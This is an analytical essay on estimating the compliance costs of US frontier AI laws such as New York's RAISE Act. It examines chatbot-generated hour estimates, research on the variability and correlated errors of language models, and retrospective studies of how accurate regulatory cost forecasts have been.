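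But the document also leaves out work that could be far more expensive. It has no item for the bill's safeguards duty, and it mentions the ban on unreasonably risky releases only as an operational risk, with no hours attached. It includes time for designing and recording safety tests but has no separate item for running them. The corrected total is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the paperwork but a poor estimate of the bill's total cost.

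The final act of March 2026 would need a new estimate.

### The case for simulated compliance officers

Despite these errors, the method has advantages. It costs almost nothing, so legislative staff could repeat an estimate whenever a bill changed. In New York, staff could have removed the hours for the audit within a day of the last amendment. Rinehart has also written a script that puts the same questions to many simulated officers at once, with different industries, resources and legal teams. An official assessment would need many interviews to cover the same variety.

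The estimates are also itemised, which makes them easier to criticise than the Commerce Department's single total of 5,000 hours. Readers can find the mistakes in the Claude document by checking its arithmetic and comparing it with the bill.

Rinehart's cross-post of the March article on the discussion site LessWrong, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, links to his data and all six chatbot conversations. He also published the AB 1018 conversations, with notes marking the models' calculation errors.

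Official paperwork estimates, the alternative, are not especially reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 of them by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. One estimate was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high. Agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgement and had few ways to check an estimate once a form was in use.

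Rinehart doesn't claim much precision for his figures. He calls them "heroic" and describes the models' answers as a "gut check" on official estimates. The answers are useful for that purpose. If a task appears in several models' answers but not in an agency's estimate, the agency should review its estimate, however many hours the models assign to the task.

### What later research has tested

No published study appears to compare language models' estimates of compliance hours with the time firms actually spent. Without one, nobody can say whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low, but research on related tasks gives some idea of where the method is likely to go wrong.

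The wording of the prompt is one source of error. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) examined how well language models write compliance documents under European rules, using a small set of invented cases. The prompt significantly affected how consistent and complete the documents were. The effect was smaller where an established framework existed and larger for loosely defined documents such as data protection impact assessments. A safety protocol under the RAISE Act is also loosely defined, so estimates of the hours it takes may be just as sensitive to wording. Rinehart's March article links to one conversation per model for the California rules and one for the Commerce Department's rule. Readers can't tell from a single conversation how much the answer would change if he repeated or reworded the question.

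Simulated people also differ from real ones in ways that could affect compliance. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that language models are less averse to losses than humans and put less weight on the future. The paper concerns economic decisions in general, so applying it to compliance officers takes some guesswork. But a real officer facing a $10 million fine may order an extra legal review that a simulated one would skip. The models would then underestimate the hours, whereas critics of high estimates would expect them to overestimate.

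Other researchers have tested skills related to cost estimation. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) measures how well ten language models judge whether an AI system complies with the European Union's AI Act. A model could do well on that test and still estimate compliance time badly. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026) uses simulated citizens to study reactions to burdensome procedures, because surveys and laboratory studies are slow and reach few people. Rinehart makes much the same case for simulating compliance officers, but this paper examines how people feel about paperwork rather than how long it takes.

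Language models seem better suited to finding the duties in a law. In guidance from George Washington University's centre for regulatory studies, Thevenard (2026) recommends using them to extract specific measures from regulatory texts, which researchers can then check by traditional methods. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, a Stanford group built an AI system to find reporting requirements in 500 million words of state statutes. The group tested the system with San Francisco's City Attorney, and the findings led to legislation that streamlined more than a third of the city's reporting requirements. The researchers are still studying what such requirements cost.

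This suggests dividing the work. A language model could list every duty in a bill, with the clause that creates it, and a lawyer could check the list against the text. People who have done similar work could then estimate the hours, and a spreadsheet could add them up. This process would probably prevent the Claude document's two clearest errors, the outdated duties and the wrong totals. Models newer than the ones Rinehart used in 2025 may also make fewer such mistakes, but they will still need evidence of how long the work takes.

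Any estimate in human hours may also soon be out of date. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Frontier developers would be among the first to benefit, since they build those systems. In the Claude document, record-keeping and redaction look easy to automate, but the 60 to 80 hours of coordination among senior managers do not, because those managers have to decide what the company is willing to promise in a document it can be fined for breaching.

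## What disagreement between estimates does and does not show

The chatbots' estimates of first-year compliance with the RAISE Act ran from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. Rinehart took this spread as evidence of "fundamental uncertainty" in the act. But estimates of the time needed to comply with the same law can differ for at least six reasons, and only one of them clearly comes from the law itself.

### Why estimates of the same law differ

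Disagreement between estimates supports Rinehart only when it comes from an unclear duty, because it then shows that the law is hard to predict. For the 2025 bill's safeguards duty, one estimator might budget for a written policy and another for months of extra testing, and the text would not show which was right.

Estimates can differ even when every clause of a bill is clear. Estimators may start from different baselines, assume different kinds of firms, read an outdated version of the bill, or make arithmetic errors.

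In the itemised Claude document, the assumption that a company has no safety protocol yet, the outdated clauses and the wrong total together account for 1,400 to 1,850 first-year hours. That is about as much as the whole spread among Rinehart's models, so two analysts who read every clause the same way could differ as much as his models did. But if he gave every chatbot the same version of the bill, outdated clauses would have raised all the estimates without moving them much further apart. Different assumptions about the type of firm and whether it already has a protocol are likelier causes of the spread, because his op-ed specifies only "a frontier model company".

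The remaining cause is chance, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 questions from federal appeals on which the judges had split, repeating each question 20 times in identical words. Even on settings meant to minimise randomness, Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 per cent. The models mostly gave conflicting answers to different questions, which suggests that unclear law was not the main cause. Only 24 questions drew conflicting answers from all three, compared with the 11 or 12 that chance alone would produce.

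The amount of random variation depends heavily on the task. On the reasoning problems in *ReasonBENCH* (2025), repeated runs account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in results. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated runs of the same model account for 34 per cent of the variation in how much the models produced, the choice of model for 51 per cent and the wording of the prompt for 4 per cent. Estimates of compliance hours probably fall between the two, because the answer is a number but the list of tasks behind it is open-ended. Rinehart reports no repeated runs for the RAISE Act. *Brittlebench* (2026) explains that nobody can separate random variation from the other causes with a single run per question.

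### Evidence that wording matters

The wording of a rule can make language models disagree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as a duty to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". The researchers asked five models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules this happened in more than 85 per cent. The researchers then told the models how to read the five rules that caused the most disagreement, for example narrowly or broadly. Disagreement generally fell, though some instructions helped much more than others.

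This is the best evidence for Rinehart's inference, and it is persuasive because the same five models judged the same conversations under every rule. Differences in the results between rules must therefore come largely from the rules themselves. A spread of estimates for one law allows no such comparison. Models also differ in how they assign numbers to any text. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), only 34.4 per cent of the variation in the models' scores came from differences between the texts. The rest came from differences between the models and from how particular models responded to particular texts.

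In Rinehart's March 2025 test, the highest of the three chatbots' estimates for the Commerce Department's fairly narrow reporting rule was about four times the lowest. For the RAISE Act, which bans unreasonably risky releases, the highest was only 2.6 times the lowest. If spread measured vagueness, the reporting rule would be the vaguer of the two, which is hard to believe. This comparison can't settle the matter, because there were only three estimates for each rule and the department's follow-up questions to companies left some room for guesswork. But it suggests that a wide spread is normal for these chatbots, even when the rule is narrow.

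Rinehart took the March disagreement as a sign of "systematic underestimation" by officials, and in June he took similar disagreement as a sign that the RAISE Act was unpredictable. A cost can be both uncertain and higher than officials think, but he did not show that the models' figures were reliable enough to correct the official ones, and those figures sometimes differed from each other by more than they differed from the official estimate. He also did not rule out the possibility that the models were simply bad at estimating hours, which could explain the disagreement even if the law's costs were predictable.

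### Uncertainty and variation between firms

Even when estimates differ for reasons other than error, the burden of a law may still be predictable. Suppose a duty takes exactly 100 hours for each new model. A firm that releases one model a year will spend 100 hours, and a firm that releases ten will spend 1,000. Estimates for the industry would vary tenfold, yet every firm could calculate its own hours exactly. More research would not narrow that range, because the firms release different numbers of models.

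Statisticians call this variability, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that better information would remove. The amount New York will charge developers for its new AI office is uncertain in the epistemic sense. Developers can't budget for the charge until the state publishes the office's costs and how it will divide them. The hours it takes to write a framework are also uncertain in this way, and timesheets from firms that have written one would reduce that uncertainty.

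An unclear duty creates epistemic uncertainty that a firm can't remove by doing research or hiring better lawyers, because only the legislature, a regulator or a court can decide what the duty means. Rinehart's argument depends on this kind of uncertainty, because a legislator can be blamed for it. But a single range of hours combines it with ordinary ignorance and differences between firms, so he can't tell how much of the range is due to the bill's drafting.

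### Disagreement as a sign of error

Computer scientists have studied disagreement between language models for a different purpose, to find wrong answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty about which model to trust. In one of its examples, two models confidently give different answers to a factual question, and both are wrong.

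Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested how well disagreement between models identifies wrong answers. They had one model answer a question, then measured how improbable the answer was according to a second model. On a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, this measure distinguished a wrong answer from a right one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty and 50 per cent for chance. The seven models were all small, and the advantage was less consistent on other kinds of question.

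Every exam question in that study had a settled answer. In its opening example, one model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a second model assigns that answer a low probability. Their disagreement is a warning that the answer is wrong, but it does not show that the date is unpredictable. Similarly, the gap between 1,070 and 2,810 hours is good evidence that at least one estimate is badly off, whether or not the act is clear.

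Ordinary errors in estimating time could produce a gap of that size. In *Think Fast* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 how long people would take to solve problems from 20 benchmarks for which they had real human times. They gave it up to 50 worked examples of similar problems with their times. With the best prompt, its estimates were off by a factor of about 1.7 on average. If one estimate is too high by that factor and another is too low by it, the higher is about three times the lower, which is more than the 2.6-fold gap for the RAISE Act. Solving a benchmark problem is a much smaller task than a year of compliance work, but as far as Rinehart's op-ed shows, his chatbots had no worked examples to go on.

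### Why agreement would prove little

If the chatbots had all answered 1,500 hours, that would not have shown that the act's cost was predictable either. Each model's estimate can be written as:

Hₘ = T + S + Eₘ

Model m's estimate is Hₘ = T + S + Eₘ, where T is the true number of hours, S is the error that all the models share, and Eₘ is that model's own error. Subtracting one estimate from another removes T and S, so the spread between estimates depends only on the models' individual errors. The estimates could agree to within 50 hours even if the shared error were 1,000 hours.

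Several studies of questions with known answers have found that models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

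A simple formula shows how much independent evidence such a group provides:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies this formula to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from the same three companies as the chatbots in Rinehart's March test. Each model picked the better of two responses more than 90 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent ones. Six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding five small open-weight models raised that to 3.8.

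Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks when estimators tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority view 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if their errors had been independent.

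None of these studies asked for estimates of hours, so their exact figures don't carry over to compliance costs. Models can also agree on a legal question that divides judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took their questions from cases with a dissenting judge. Any two of their models agreed on the winner 70 to 79 per cent of the time, but the models agreed with the court only 46 to 54 per cent of the time. The five models in the study by He and colleagues also tended to read rules broadly. If chatbots all read an unclear duty in the RAISE Act broadly, their estimates might be similar, but a court could still read the duty narrowly.

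### Ranges that are too narrow

A chatbot's own range of hours is also a poor guide to how uncertain the cost is. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities that became known only later, such as the size of the 2025 shortfall in silver supply. The models could search a collection of news articles, and had to give a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the answer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the answer 79.1 per cent of the time, and the worst model did so 61.5 per cent of the time. Most models scored above 80 per cent when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65 per cent when it was above 100,000.

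Asking for more certainty may not produce ranges that are more likely to contain the answer. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, gave small models rough estimation problems, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. When they asked GPT-4o-mini for ranges with 90 per cent confidence, 63 per cent contained the answer, and asking for 99 per cent confidence raised that only to 64 per cent. The researchers could correct this by measuring how far known answers fell outside the models' ranges and widening new ranges by a matching amount.

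Ranges for compliance hours may well be too narrow too. If so, the true cost of the RAISE Act could easily lie outside 1,070 to 2,810 hours, and Rinehart's spread understates the uncertainty. That would support his claim that the cost was uncertain, but not that the law is to blame, because the models were also overconfident about silver and pennies.

### A better test

A controlled experiment could find out how much of the spread comes from the law. The analyst would:

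1. Choose one text. For New York, this would be the act as amended in March 2026.
2. Describe one firm and its baseline. For example, it already complies with California's SB 53, releases two frontier models a year and has one reportable incident.
3. Ask for hours duty by duty, and add them up in a spreadsheet instead of relying on the model's total.
4. Put the identical query to each model at least 20 times, in a new conversation each time.
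5. Change one thing at a time, such as the baseline, the firm or the wording of the prompt, and return it to its original setting before changing the next.
6. Give an unclear duty a definite meaning, and run the queries again. For the 72-hour incident report, this could mean stating exactly when the period begins.
7. Do the same with a precise rule that requires a similar amount of work, such as filing a fixed list of documents.
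8. Do the same with a rule for which firms have recorded their actual hours.

The precise rule shows how much the models' estimates differ when there is little to interpret. Checking the estimates for the rule of known cost against that cost shows whether the models share an error, which comparing them with each other cannot reveal. With several rules of known cost, the analyst could also widen the models' ranges as Epstein and colleagues did.

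If every model answers the same number of times, the analyst can divide the total variance, V, into two parts:

V = W + B

W = (1/M) Σ sₘ²

B = (1/M) Σ (h̄ₘ − h̄)²

M is the number of models. For each model m, sₘ² is the variance of its repeated answers and h̄ₘ is their average, while h̄ is the average of all the answers. W, the within-model part, comes from random variation between runs. B, the between-model part, comes from differences between the models' averages.

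The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Model | Three answers (hours) | Average | Variance of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 | 1,200 | 6,667 |
| B | 1,500, 1,800, 2,100 | 1,800 | 60,000 |
| C | 2,200, 2,400, 2,600 | 2,400 | 26,667 |

W is the average of the last column, or 31,111. The three averages are 600 hours below, equal to, and 600 hours above the overall average of 1,800, so B is (600² + 0² + 600²) / 3, or 240,000. The total is 271,111, and about 89 per cent of it comes from differences between the models. A little of that share is random variation that remains after averaging only three runs per model, so the real test needs more runs.

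Suppose the analyst gives the unclear duty a definite meaning and the models' averages move to 1,500, 1,800 and 2,100 hours. B falls to 60,000, so three quarters of the disagreement between the models has gone. That would be real support for Rinehart. If the averages hardly moved, the unclear duty would not be the main cause of the disagreement.

Any extra detail in a prompt might bring the answers closer together, so the analyst should add a similar amount of detail to the precise rule and see whether its spread shrinks just as much. The two rules may also take different numbers of hours, so it is fairer to divide each estimate by the average for its rule before comparing the spreads.

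Running each model more times will reduce the effect of chance on its average, but it will not make the models' estimates match. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting the main estimate along with how the result changes with the choice of model.

It may be easier to test the clarity of a duty without asking about hours. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask people, or models playing different people, whether a policy permits a particular case and whether it prohibits it. The more their answers conflict across a set of cases, the more ambiguous the policy. For the RAISE Act, the cases could be descriptions of incidents, and the question could be whether the developer must report each one. The researchers tried their method on 20 campus speech policies.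 The simulated people's ranking of the policies correlated only moderately (0.48) with the real people's ranking, so real lawyers should answer at least some of the questions. The scores can show that one draft is more ambiguous than another for the same cases and people, but not that a law is too ambiguous.

### Uncertain costs and large costs

Even if this test showed that the hours needed to comply with the act were unpredictable, those hours might still be too few to matter. A fixed fee of $10 million would be predictable, but it would cost far more than compliance would by any of the chatbots' estimates.

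At the California assessment's blended wage of $56.40 an hour, 1,070 hours cost about $60,000. At $395 an hour, the contract engineer's rate that Rinehart used in March, 2,810 hours cost about $1.1 million. Most of the difference comes from the wage, which is seven times as high in the second calculation, while the hours are 2.6 times as high. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, the two amounts are about 0.01 and 0.2 per cent of one year's revenue. The bill that Rinehart described applied to models costing at least $100 million to train, so even the higher amount is at most about 1 per cent of the cost of training one such model.

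A good objection to estimates based on staff hours is that they leave out the largest costs, such as delayed or blocked releases. The fines of $5 million to $15 million that Rinehart mentions would also far exceed the cost of those hours.

But the reply also weakens the argument from the chatbots' disagreement. Rinehart asked the chatbots to estimate only hours, so the spread in their answers is not evidence about the cost of a delay, a fine or a blocked release. Those costs may have been very hard to predict under the 2025 bill, especially because it banned unreasonably risky models. To show that, he would have had to ask which models the ban might stop, how likely that was, and how much a developer would lose.

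## Checking estimates against what compliance has actually cost

Comparing estimates cannot expose an error they all share, so checking them requires finding out what firms actually spent. The Government Accountability Office found in 2018 that agencies have few ways to find out what firms spend on paperwork. The evidence is better for environmental and safety rules, because researchers have recalculated the costs of several dozen of them years later.

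### How official forecasts have fared

The Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) compares forecasts with outcomes for 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996. The office, which reviews major rules for the White House, counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25 per cent of it. Sorting its list by agency gives these results for cost:

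| Agency | Rules | Too high | Accurate | Too low | No later cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 18 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | 13 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Department of Energy | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
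| **All** | **47** | **16** | **12** | **12** | **7** |

Forecasts were too high slightly more often than too low, but the difference comes entirely from the Department of Energy's efficiency standards for home appliances. Excluding those standards, twelve forecasts were too high and twelve were too low.

The errors were less balanced in size. Where the office gives a size, the largest underestimate was by a factor of 2, for the third brake light on cars. Six overestimates were by a factor of 5 or more, and the forecast for banning the pesticide propargite on strawberries was 24 times too high. But the office gives a size for only five of the twelve underestimates, so some of the other seven may have been large.

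Only 12 of the 40 official forecasts with a known outcome were accurate, and the other 28 missed by more than 25 per cent. This is a warning for anyone estimating the cost of an AI law. The corrected version of the Claude document's estimate for the RAISE Act, 1,100 to 1,550 hours, allows for an error of about 17 per cent either side of its midpoint. The agencies that made the official forecasts had far more time and data. The comparison is rough, because the 47 rules are not a random sample. The office had reviewed more than 1,100 major rules since 1980 and could not say why researchers had picked these. Thirteen of the 47 ban or restrict a pesticide.

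*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) found that forecasts of total cost erred more clearly in one direction. They were too high for 14 of its 28 rules and too low for only 3. But for EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and the wrong ones were too high about as often as too low. The budget office took about ten of its verdicts wholly or partly from Harrington and colleagues, so the two collections are not independent evidence.

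A forecast of total cost can be right even when the forecast of unit cost is wrong, because the total also depends on quantity. The working-paper version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), gives an invented example. An agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. If 200 plants spend $100,000 each instead, the total is still $20 million, even though both inputs were wrong by a factor of two. The Commerce Department's total of 5,000 hours could likewise prove accurate even if its inputs were wrong.

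Total spending can also be low because firms did not comply. Spending on OSHA's rule for coke ovens, where steelmakers bake coal, was far below the forecast, mainly because many firms never fully met the rule. Yet the Office of Management and Budget lists the rule's cost as underestimated and notes that the engineering controls the rule called for were not feasible. Both assessments are defensible, because full compliance would have cost more than expected even though firms spent less in total.

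Researchers can also look at the same facts and disagree about whether a forecast was too high or too low. After the EPA banned the pesticide dinoseb, it let peanut farmers use a cheaper substitute, paraquat. Harrington and colleagues counted this as a saving, so they judged the original cost forecast too high. The budget office judged the forecast too low. It pointed out that nobody had estimated the crops lost by switching to a weaker product, and that the EPA had granted the exemption because the ban was working out worse than expected.

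Later studies of EPA rules point the same way, but weakly. Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) made 34 comparisons across nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The EPA's *Retrospective Study of the Costs of EPA Regulations* (2014) reports that its four case studies were often limited by a lack of comprehensive cost information. Those case studies covered five rules, according to *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations* (Kopits, McGartland and colleagues, 2014). *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) looked at studies of 13 significant EPA rules. Most of those studies examined how firms had complied, but only some examined the cost per unit. The actual cost of compliance is therefore hard to determine even where an agency has regulated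 an industry for decades.

### Why forecasts miss

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation? (2011)*, an EPA working paper, describes innovation as the most common explanation for cost forecasts that prove too high. Agencies often have to show that firms can comply with existing technology, so they cannot assume that someone will invent a cheaper method. In 1986, when American officials were estimating the cost of phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals called CFCs, no company had a commercial process for making the coolant HFC-134a. From 1991, most new American cars with air conditioning used it.

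Firms have the most room to innovate when a rule lets them choose how to comply. The Harrington working paper includes eight schemes based on economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, and the cost forecast was too high for seven of them. Industries also often found cheaper methods while a rule was delayed, and meeting an earlier deadline might have cost them about as much as forecast.

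Analysts also misjudge the baseline. Forecasts for the 1990 cuts in sulphur dioxide missed about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, largely because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal easier to get.

Agencies do not always update their cost estimates when rules change late in the process. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of twelve rules, all of which were changed during drafting in ways that reduced costs. They found no formal study of how often final estimates reflect such changes, but they have observed that agencies miss many of them. The outdated audit hours in the Claude document are an example from AI.

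Agencies also get most of their data from the firms they regulate. In a study of water-pollution rules from the 1970s, industry wrote most of the comments, and the cost estimates rose from draft to draft. Firms have much more reason to object to a forecast that is too low than to one that is too high. Early industry forecasts for sulphur dioxide reached $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. California's estimate of 120 hours for a risk assessment also came from industry sources, so it may be high for the same reason.

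Other estimates have been too low. In its cost estimates for three of five hazardous-waste rules, the EPA left out discarded items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, partly because it was unsure whether the rules covered them. Officials later decided that they did. When the EPA eventually exempted these items, it put the saving at $200 million. An AI law could similarly cost more than estimated if regulators read "critical safety incident" more broadly than the estimators had. Programmes can also grow beyond their original scope. Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic sites, was meant for a few big sites but became one of the country's largest environmental programmes.

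### What carries over to AI

Environmental forecasts tended to be high, but that alone does not justify lowering an AI estimate. They were high mostly because they overestimated quantities, such as the number of workers exposed to cotton dust. For frontier AI laws, the main unknown is a unit cost, the hours each company will spend, and the EPA and OSHA overestimated some unit costs and underestimated others. However, an AI estimate is probably too high if its baseline ignores work that developers already do.

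Innovation may also cut costs less for AI developers than for factories. A factory can replace an expensive filter with a cleaner process, but a developer that has to report an incident within 72 hours still has to find out what happened. Developers have more room to innovate in testing and security, where the state laws mostly let them choose the method.

These studies also provide little evidence about the costs that matter most to a frontier developer. They check agencies' forecasts of direct spending, which only sometimes include legal work and never include disrupted production or lost management time. An agency's forecast could therefore pass the 25 per cent test and still omit the largest cost. Such a cost can be large. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to disappear,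 a loss that counting hours at the surviving companies would have missed.

### Measuring cost from staffing

Trebbi and Zhang (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, avoid forecasts altogether and look at whom firms employ. They started with a federal database that lists 19,636 work tasks by occupation and rated how closely each task relates to regulation. They then combined the ratings with wage data from a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. In simplified form, the calculation is:

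R = Σ sₖrₖ

R is the share of a firm's wage bill spent on regulatory work, sₖ is the share paid to occupation k, and rₖ is the share of that occupation's work that relates to regulation. Suppose a firm pays 1 per cent of its wages to compliance officers, who spend 80 per cent of their time on regulation, and 5 per cent to security engineers, who spend 10 per cent of theirs. If no other staff do regulatory work, R is 0.8 + 0.5, or 1.3 per cent.

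The average firm in Trebbi and Zhang's data spent 1.34 per cent on compliance. The share was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones. When they tested the measure against known changes in the law, such as the 2009 act on credit card issuers, it picked them up.

At the average share, a large frontier developer with a wage bill of $1 billion would spend $13.4 million a year complying with all regulation, from tax to workplace safety. The highest chatbot estimate for the RAISE Act, $815,000, is about 0.08 per cent of that wage bill.

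The method works better for a developer, which has its own payroll data, than for an outsider. It leaves out equipment, forgone profit and work by outside lawyers and consultants. Surveys that Trebbi and Zhang cite put outside advisers at only 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, but the share could be much higher for a law that requires an independent audit. The measure also counts all regulatory work, including work that a firm would do without the law. This is a serious problem for a frontier developer, because a researcher who tests whether a model can help with biological weapons may be doing so for the law, the company's own policy and its customers at once.

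### The European figures of 17 per cent and €400,000

People arguing about American AI bills often cite two older figures for the European Union's AI Act, an overhead of 17 per cent on the cost of an AI system and a cost of up to €400,000 for a small company. Both go back to a 2021 study that the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission, when the act was still a proposal.

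The study estimated the cost of the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The 17 per cent is what those duties would add to the cost of a system that takes about €170,000 to build. Members of the research team later explained that it applies only to a company that does none of the required work already, which makes it an upper limit. The €400,000 is roughly the study's highest figure for setting up a quality management system from scratch and maintaining it for a year. A company that already has such a system would not pay that again.

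Neither figure describes a frontier developer. The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models; legislators added those duties later. Applying the percentage to a frontier model's training cost doesn't work either. Seventeen per cent of a $100 million training run is $17 million, about 20 times the cost of the 2,810 hours, but the time needed to write a safety framework doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of training the model.

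### Frontier developers under SB 53 and the EU code

Large frontier developers have had to comply with California's SB 53 since January 2026, so they should now have evidence of what compliance actually costs. The law itself will make little of that evidence public, because the documents it requires cover risks and safeguards, not the hours and fees spent on compliance.

The major developers had apparently already published frameworks, but the threat of a fine gives their lawyers more reason to check every sentence. The requirements to report incidents to the state by fixed deadlines and to write quarterly summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models are more likely to have created new work.

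How much work compliance takes depends partly on decisions that California has yet to make. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists among these decisions which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. Singer, Bateman and colleagues also expect incidents to become more frequent as models improve. If so, a developer's reporting costs could rise from year to year, whereas California's privacy economists assumed that the later years of compliance would be much cheaper than the first.

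According to O'Keefe and Frazier, an early version of a California bill on chatbots for children would have set up a state board, which an official estimate put at $7.5 million to $15 million a year. If New York's AI office cost as much and five developers split the expense equally, each would pay a fee of $1.5 million to $3 million a year, though this is a guess based on an analogy. None of these figures is an audited record of what a frontier developer has spent.

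The RAISE Act's sponsors, Senator Gounardes and Assemblymember Bores, have pointed to Europe instead. In August 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The sponsors argued that this showed it was "always a lie" to claim that developers could not follow such rules (Gounardes, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025).

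They have a point about feasibility, since a company is unlikely to promise something it thinks is impossible. But signing is weak evidence about cost. The AI Act binds these companies whether or not they sign, and O'Keefe and Frazier note that the act lets developers use such codes to demonstrate compliance. Signing may have been the cheapest way to meet duties they already had. At most it shows that they preferred the code to proving compliance some other way or leaving the European market, and companies would pay a great deal to avoid leaving. The bill Gounardes and Bores were defending also still banned unreasonably risky releases, and signing the European code gave no indication of how a New York court would interpret that ban.

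The European code lowers the extra cost of American laws, because a developer that has assessed a model's risks for the EU can reuse much of the work for New York. But adding up separate estimates of each law's extra cost can understate the total. Suppose one 500-hour risk assessment satisfies the EU, California and New York. An analyst of each law could follow the usual method, count the work required by the other two as part of the baseline, and report a cost of zero. The combined total would then leave out all 500 hours.

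### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

Innovation cut the cost of complying with many environmental rules, and AI could do the same for the rules AI developers face. O'Keefe and Frazier, in a paper for the Institute for Law and AI, expect AI agents to test other models for dangerous abilities, monitor for incidents, draft transparency reports, track changes in the law and answer regulators' questions. If the rules stay the same, the cost of following them should fall.

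O'Keefe and Frazier say that automation can't remove every compliance cost. Software can't guard a data centre, and some tests need people to try to break a model's safeguards by hand. If a law made developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, automation wouldn't shorten the wait. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore expect larger remaining costs than the law professor Paul Ohm, who has argued that automation will bring compliance costs close to zero. Their view seems closer to the truth for frontier developers, whose largest cost is probably not paperwork.

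Timing is harder, because a law that takes effect before the tools exist imposes the full cost, even if compliance later becomes cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest "automatability triggers", clauses that bring a duty into force only once software can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a ban on unauthorised exports of the weights of models that would help an amateur engineer a pathogen. The ban would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could identify such models with error rates of at most 1 per cent and at a cost of at most $10,000 per model.

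A model able to help with a pathogen could arrive before the tool that can detect it. O'Keefe and Frazier concede this and say a trigger's value depends on whether policymakers worry more about acting too early or too late. For rare and very large harms, this makes a trigger a poor fit for the most important duties, though it could work well for record-keeping. They also acknowledge that officials would struggle to measure how much a tool saves, and that someone could use the detector to train a dangerous model.

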